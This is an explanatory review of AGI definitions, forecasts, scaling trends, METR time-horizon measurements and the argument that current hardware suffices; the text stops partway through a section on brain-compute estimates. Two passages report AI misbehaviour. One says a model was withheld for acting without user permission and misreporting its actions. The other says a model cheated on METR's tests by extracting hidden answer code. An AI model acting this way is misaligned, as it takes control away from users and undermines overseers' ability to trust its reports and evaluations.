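# Short AGI timelines and the claim that existing hardware is enough

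## What is being claimed: AGI, timelines and existing hardware

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does nearly all the cognitive work people do at a computer at least as well as skilled people do. Some definitions require more than this, and others less. Many leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, and some of them think the world already has the computer hardware for it. A smaller group thinks AGI already exists. Others think it is decades away, or that the present kind of AI will never reach it.

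The best-known statement of the hardware claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 31 October 2024, he and three colleagues answered questions on the discussion site Reddit. One user asked whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would take "something entirely different". Altman's whole answer, in the lightly edited text of AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024), was "We believe it is achievable with current hardware."

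Press coverage then exaggerated or added to Altman's Reddit answer about AGI. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won’t be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* quoted the answer correctly, but under a headline that changed AGI to "superintelligence". Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* added that it would take $7 trillion, 36 semiconductor plants and many years of building. The $7 trillion figure comes from a separate plan. According to Fortune (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion so that OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers could build chip factories together. A second Fortune (2024) article put the upper figure at 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Altman did not mention the plan in his Reddit answer, and the two do not contradict each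 other, since he could think existing chips are the right kind and still want far more of them.

### Three readings of "current hardware"

The phrase "existing hardware" can refer to the existing kind of chip, meaning that AGI will run on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and their ordinary successors, and nobody has to invent a new sort of computer first. It can also refer to a single existing machine, meaning that one computer somebody owns today could run an AGI with the right software. Or it can refer to all the chips already in data centers, meaning that they would be enough to create AGI even if every chip factory closed tomorrow.

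These claims differ in strength. Someone who accepts the claim about kinds of chip may still believe that AGI needs a hundred times as many chips as exist. Arguments about a single machine usually start from estimates of how much computing the human brain does. The claim about the installed stock matters most in practice, because if it is true, shortages of chips or electricity cannot prevent AGI, and the only obstacle is missing ideas.

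Altman's words support only the reading that existing kinds of chip are enough. The user had offered a choice between known hardware and something entirely different, and Altman chose known hardware without saying how much of it would be needed. In the same session, when somebody asked why the next model was taking so long, he complained of "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" over how OpenAI divided up its computing power, which suggests he did not think the company already had enough. *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), a summary on OpenAI's user forum, also lists an "architecture breakthrough", perhaps one that existing models would propose, among the things that might help, so the answer allowed for new software ideas too.

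In *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, Tangermann called Altman's remark fairly empty without an explanation of what "current hardware" meant, and compared it with Elon Musk's old promise that Tesla's cars already had the hardware to drive themselves. Tesla removed that promise from its website in August 2024, and Musk later admitted that even the newest cars might fall short. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the comparison is less so, at least on the modest reading of Altman's claim. Musk's promise concerned a fixed machine the customer had already bought, whereas the owner of a data center can keep adding chips of the same kind.

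In June 2025 Altman said that computers as we now think of them "were designed for a world without AI". He was talking about the devices people use, not about which chips could train or run an AGI. OpenAI had just bought the start-up of Jony Ive, formerly Apple's lead designer, and Altman wanted a device that has more information about its owner's surroundings and relies less on typing and screens. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says "current computers were designed for a world without AI"* contrasted the remark with his earlier claim, but the remark doesn't show that he changed his mind.

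### Compute, training and running

Whether hardware is "enough" depends on what it has to do. Companies *train* a model once, at great cost, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. They then *run* the finished model, which engineers call inference, every time somebody uses it. Both jobs consume *compute*, or computing power. Engineers count it in operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic) or in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Scaling* means improving models by using more compute, more data and more parameters. *Software efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and *effective compute* combines the two:

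effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency relative to a base year

In an invented example, a company owns chips that together do 10^18 useful operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it can use about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train a model. A year later, its researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a third of the operations. Software efficiency has tripled, so another 100 days on the same chips provide about 2.6 × 10^25 operations of effective compute. If the company also quadruples its number of chips, effective compute over 100 days rises to about 10^26 operations, twelve times the original amount. Running the finished model is a separate calculation. If one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, the original chips can run 10,000 copies at once.

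A stock of chips that is too small to create a model in reasonable time may therefore be more than enough to run it. Better software can also make an insufficient stock sufficient without any change to the chips.

Counting chips also overstates what they can do together. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, explains the reason in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. If computation takes up half of a job's time, even infinitely fast computation only doubles the overall speed, because the other half (moving data between machines, for instance) takes as long as before. A hundred thousand chips with fast links in one building are therefore far better for training than the same number scattered among thousands of owners. Whether the installed stock is enough depends partly on how much of it could work on one problem.

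### Four definitions of AGI

The term "AGI" in Altman's sentence is no clearer. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces it to a little-noticed 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in the early 2000s. He and his collaborators wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problems, unlike the single-task programs of the day.

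OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets two conditions, autonomy and economic value. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that it leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Language models wrote most of the draft of this review for the research organization RAND, and the human authors checked it. According to reporting by The Information that Kahn repeats, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft used a cruder definition, treating AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

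Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework uses grades instead of a single threshold. It rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs, so people can agree that a system is general and still disagree about how good it is. A "competent" general system matches at least the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a system at the highest grade outperforms everyone. The framework also describes levels of increasing autonomy.

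Under broader definitions, an AGI must be able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Legg defines AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and calls this the minimum bar. Researchers have tried to make this measurable. In March 2026 Legg and colleagues proposed ten mental faculties, including memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and suggested that an AGI must at least match the median adult on all ten. A team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had already split intelligence into ten domains taken from psychological testing, with a well-educated adult as the standard. On their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

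The strictest of the four, which Sarma and colleagues list as "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", is a system that matches or beats top professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to unfamiliar situations. No single human comes close to this. Ryan Greenblatt introduced this definition in 2024, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted it, because such a system could take over almost all remote work.

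### How the date moves with the definition

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, best given as a probability for each date. The forecast can move by decades depending on the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarize, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the similar-sounding milestone "full automation of labor," the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, since they interpret the labor question as being about when businesses will actually use the machines. Another part comes from wording, since different phrasings of the same definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

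The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, was about 2033 in early 2026. Its question has to use checkable criteria, which set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, so part of the gap between 2033 and the survey's 2047 comes from the question rather than from disagreement about technology. The timing of the forecasts also matters, since the survey is more than two years older.

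Different professions also tend to forecast different events. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that built it. Economists tend to forecast when it will show up in productivity and jobs. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right. But differences in wording don't explain the whole dispute, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organization, with the same data and the same definition, reach very different conclusions.

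### The view that AGI is already here

AGI already exists if the bar for it is set low enough. The most careful case for this is a Comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Johnson set out the argument for their university. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that general intelligence requires breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. It does not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. It also need not work the way a brain does or exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence.

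They then judge machines as we judge one another, by accumulating evidence instead of looking for one decisive test. The lowest tier of evidence is literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They argue that the leading language models have passed the lower two tiers, and that the superhuman tier cannot be a condition for AGI because hardly any person meets it. Some critics object that models state falsehoods with confidence, and they reply that people have false memories and biases. They answer the objection that models have no body by citing Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

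These replies work well against anyone who demands perfection, but less well against the objection that models have poor memory. Kahn, describing the DeepMind framework of March 2026, notes that models trailed even average people in learning from experience and keeping long-term memories. The San Diego authors say that a demand for instant learning asks more than we ask of individual humans, and perhaps it does. But a new employee who forgot the previous week's instructions every Monday would reasonably lose the job. The main disagreement is over how much weight to give this one ability.

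Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI earlier still, to the first large language models, because he thinks generality came with language. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that those models were barely articulate but general, since one could ask them to do an open-ended set of things, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Two of the researchers who built the field under the name AGI disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel comes close to conceding that the model is AGI by the standard of OpenAI's charter, since he says it does the same things faster than he can.

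Huang's claim is the one that made the news, but it is much weaker. It amounts to saying that an AI might get lucky with one product. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last, and imagined an AI making a small app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before the company goes out of business. He added that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was "zero percent".

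Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang returned to the subject of AGI on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced Astra. "AGI has arrived," he wrote, in a post that ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* reproduced. He also named the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained the model and said that 400,000 more GPUs would come online next. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, pointed to his commercial interest in the claim.

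His hardware figure, "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72", caused some confusion. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* treats it as 100,000 whole systems, which at 72 GPUs each would be more than seven million GPUs. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, took it as 100,000 GPUs, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it used over 100,000 at a site in Texas. Nvidia had announced the Blackwell design in March 2024, seven months before Altman's answer on Reddit. Anyone who accepts Astra as AGI should therefore also accept that an existing kind of chip was enough, but it would not follow that the chips already installed in October 2024 were enough.

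In the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself to an interviewer as "basically 70 to 80% there" on the question of AGI. R&D World reports that he expected a "jagged" AGI within a couple of years, one that would be superhuman at many tasks and at least competent at almost any intellectual task done on a computer. By September, at Astra's launch, he was saying that people would probably look back on "about this time" as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

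The best evidence for them is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It got that score with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that the organizers, the ARC Prize Foundation, use for every company's models. The foundation said that a full score would not prove AGI, since closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of real life. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to a different test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. It consists of ten varied tasks, and they proposed treating success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

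People would disagree much less about whether AGI has arrived if they said how much supervision the AI gets. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes AI that does well-defined tasks under supervision, AI that can be left to work alone, and AI that surpasses everyone. People who say AGI has arrived nearly always mean the first kind. OpenAI gave a reason for caution in late September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. The next day, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", although the legal definition remained unchanged for the time being.

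Definitions of AGI also differ on whether they include physical tasks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers dating from 1859. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports. LeCun's point counts against claims of human-level ability in every area, but not against a definition limited to work at a computer.

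The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Models like these often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use.

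## The case that AGI is near on the present course

Most people who expect AGI within a few years expect it to come from methods already in use. They argue that several ways of improving AI models have each kept working, that their effects multiply, and that a few more years at this rate will bring models to expert level at most computer work. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made this case in its *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, revised October 2026). He names four sources of improvement: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent.

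Todd doesn't think the growth can go on indefinitely, because each source needs rapidly growing amounts of compute and research labor, and he expects both to become hard to multiply after about 2030. Progress will then slow unless AI has become good enough to help sustain it. That is why he puts so much weight on the next few years.

### Pretraining

Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right token likelier, then repeats this over trillions of tokens. Researchers call the average prediction error the *loss*. In 2022 a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

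L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from having too small a model and too little data. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. A second formula gives the approximate compute in operations:

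C ≈ 6ND

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and computing how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, training takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and cuts this avoidable error roughly in half, to about 0.12. The return is predictable, but steady gains require exponential growth in spending.

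The formula doesn't predict which abilities appear at which loss, so Todd relies on the observation that scores on many tests have also risen steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. By his figures, that compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better methods have made each operation about three times as effective each year. Together, these give roughly twelvefold growth in effective compute per year. At that rate, by about 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That would be as large a step as the one from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4.

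Pretraining runs have lately grown more slowly than this. Todd thinks this is because companies found better uses for the compute. He points to Anthropic's Mythos, a spring 2026 model that scored well above trend, probably because its pretraining run was unusually large.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A pretrained model imitates text, including bad text. Companies first corrected this by having people rate the model's answers and adjusting it toward the answers those people preferred. A newer method replaces the human rater with a check on whether the answer is right. The training program gives the model problems with known answers, such as mathematics puzzles, and the model writes out a chain of reasoning for each. When the final answer is correct, the program adjusts the parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely.

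Before 2023 this mostly failed. Early models made so many mistakes per step that they seldom reached a right answer, which left nothing to reinforce. Better pretraining solved that problem. In late 2024 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o and produced o1, which scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer but other people can't, even with a search engine. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced much of the result with a simple version of the method, using compute that Todd values at only $1 million.

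Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of good training text. A company can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions with their full reasoning, and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, and its solutions become the next batch of training text.

AI has progressed faster than Todd himself forecast. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He had placed many of his estimates halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster trend that followed, but progress stayed on the faster one.

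But some of that speed came from a low starting point. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, so companies could multiply that share many times without buying more chips. It now takes more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

### More compute for each answer

A model that reasons in writing can use more compute to reason for longer before it answers. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully produce about as much reasoning as a person might think in a minute, and o1 about an hour's worth, or 10,000 tokens. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it let the model reason for up to 100 times longer than normal. In September 2026, a system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. It produced over 100 billion tokens, which Todd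 equates to about a thousand years of human thought.

A cruder technique is to run the same problem 10, 100 or 1,000 times and take the most common answer. With either technique, a customer with an important problem can pay a lot now for results that will be cheap in a couple of years. Developers can also train a new model to give the expensive answers directly, then have it reason at length to reach even better ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar loop to reach superhuman strength at the board game Go within days.

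### Agent software

An *agent* is a model inside a program that gives it a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model writes a plan and uses a tool, the program records the result in memory, and the model revises the plan. These steps repeat until the agent achieves the goal or the goal proves unachievable.

Small gains in reliability let an agent complete much longer tasks. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. This helps explain why agents seemed useless for so long and then improved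 abruptly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

The four sources also reinforce one another. Better pretraining made reinforcement learning possible, which made long reasoning reliable enough to be worth paying for. Reliable reasoning makes agents work, and the tasks they complete become training material. However, only compute and software efficiency can literally be multiplied together. No formula converts all four sources into a level of ability, so the argument needs a direct measurement of what models can do.

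### How METR measures task length

The usual measure of a model's ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each is self-contained, with a result that a program can check. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average attempt most of the tasks under the same instructions as the AI, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length. Then each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve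 to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Those values imply a β of about 0.6, which means success falls slowly with task length. The model would complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks but fail nearly 20% of one-hour tasks.

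A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human contractors about 12 hours, not to how long the model works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the contractors start each task with as little context as a new hire, and that an employee who knows the project might need much less time.

### The trend and the latest values

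METR first found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated (METR 2026). The doubling time since 2019 was still between six and seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Forecasters have mostly used somewhat longer doubling times for the recent trend. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, settled on 4 and 4.5 months in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

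The table's first three rows use METR's January estimates. The next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October, after a small correction to the method. For Mythos Preview, 80,000 Hours gives an 80% horizon of three hours, while the writer Ramez Naam gives four.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
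| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | over 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra responded with *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), in which she warned readers not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks that the model couldn't do, and people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

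METR's analysis of its own method suggests that its recent 50% horizon estimates are more likely too high than too low. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and raised its 50% horizon from 9 hours to 12. Excluding tasks that are publicly available online gives 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the figure too. However, most of these corrections would raise the 80% horizon.

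Cheating also makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test, and in one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

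In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

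### Extending the line

The time until a model reaches a given task length follows from a short formula:

months needed = doubling time × log2(target length ÷ present length)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. A 50% horizon of 40 hours must double 2.1 times to reach a month and 5.6 times to reach a year. The 80% horizon, which Todd puts at three hours for September 2026, must double 5.8 times to reach a month and 9.4 times to reach a year. The table shows the resulting dates, with the recent trend's doubling time rounded to four months.

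| Starting point | Month-long tasks, 4-month doubling | Month-long tasks, 7-month doubling | Year-long tasks, 4-month doubling | Year-long tasks, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | July 2027 | early 2028 | October 2028 | early 2030 |
| 3 hours at 80% success, September 2026 | August 2028 | early 2030 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting value. If the true 50% horizon today is 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the first row moves back by one doubling time, which is four months at the fast rate or seven at the slow one. Switching from the fast rate to the slow one delays the date for year-long tasks at 80% success by more than two years.

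All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant. There are decent reasons to expect it to lengthen. Reinforcement learning has used up its easy growth, and Todd himself expects the growth of compute to slow after 2028. Others expect it to shorten, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks has learned most of what it needs for several months. Todd relays that argument in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and one of his readers made the good objection that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well is not automatically ready to lead a project lasting years. AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up its own development, and METR concluded in November that it probably already does speed up development at Anthropic.

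### Did progress really accelerate?

The difference between four and seven months would mean little if the faster trend were an accident of METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) using four measures of ability. One was METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling forms a straight line. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from dozens of tests. Epoch built the other two, one from a group of mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

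Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. To avoid favoring flexible curves just because they follow past data closely, it fitted each curve to only the early results and checked how well it predicted later models. It then repeated the check, adding one more result to the fitted data each time, until it reached the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit's last result.

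Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models such as o1 and its successors. Scores jumped with the first reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for, though Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

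This supports using the faster rate, at least for the kinds of work the tests cover. It is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating, because two straight lines describe a single change of pace. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

The ECI has kept rising since. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Thirteen months earlier, GPT-5 scored about 150. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relays a rule of thumb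 that about five ECI points have gone with one doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's data. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to METR's direct estimate. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely on coding, but they were built in quite different ways.

A single model's score is less informative. On Anthropic's internal version of the index (AECI), Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months, but when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and a one-time increase in training compute.

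### From long software tasks to general ability

The argument is weakest when it extends progress in software to other kinds of work. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the same complaint about METR's graph, and adds that success half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. Ordinary work also differs in kind from test tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that it often depends on other people, has goals that change along the way, and produces results that people disagree about.

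METR agrees with much of this. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In companies' own work, the tasks that models can complete reliably are far shorter than on METR's test. Naam puts the length at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, at 80% success.

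Todd states the objection about as strongly as its supporters do. AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones, because nobody can check the results quickly enough to train on them. If coding is half of an engineer's job, making it ten times faster less than doubles the engineer's total output.

He answers that AI is worse at messy work but is improving there too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though at very different levels and with less reliable data. If the trends are parallel, a low level only delays the result. A field where models can handle tasks only a hundredth as long is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one.

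The gains might also spread to other fields. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it. It's usually easier to judge a business plan than to write a good one, so one model can grade another's attempts and provide a usable, if noisy, training signal. Todd puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year, after more than tripling every year for over four years. Four more years of such growth would bring it to about $10 trillion, which he thinks only something close to AGI could earn. He calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess.

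This answer depends mostly on the claim that the trends are parallel, and the evidence for that claim is thin. METR's July 2025 comparison still relied on tests with definite scores, so it provides little evidence about work that nobody can score. Revenue covers a wider range of work, but it also grows when more customers adopt existing abilities. The case is strong for well-specified work at a computer, but it remains a reasonable guess for jobs made up mostly of judgment and coordination.

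### Who holds this view, and why

The leaders of the three best-known AI companies all expect AGI soon. Altman said in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it will be better than people at essentially everything before long. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also thinks AGI is only a few years away. Todd considers the chief executives too optimistic. He gives roughly 40% to a scenario in which AI transforms the world within the next few years, and says his numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

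The AI Futures Project relies less on the weakest step than the others do. Kokotajlo and Lifland use METR's trend mainly to forecast when AI will be able to take over software engineering, which is close to what METR measures. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On this view, AI has to become good enough at AI research to find the methods its own training lacks, so it doesn't have to learn law or management the way it learned coding.

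## The case that existing chips are already enough

Most forecasts of near-term AGI assume several more years of fast growth in compute. According to an older argument, computers became powerful enough some time ago and only the software is missing. The argument starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system of limited size can do all the thinking that people do. If a computer can perform as many operations per second as that thinking takes, the right program should let it think as well as a person. It is difficult to estimate how many operations per second that is.

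### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, got his number from the eye. The retina reports edges and movement in about a million patches of an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for each such report, so Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, calculated:

1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

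The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 instructions per second. This assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Moravec thought simulating every neuron would take more.

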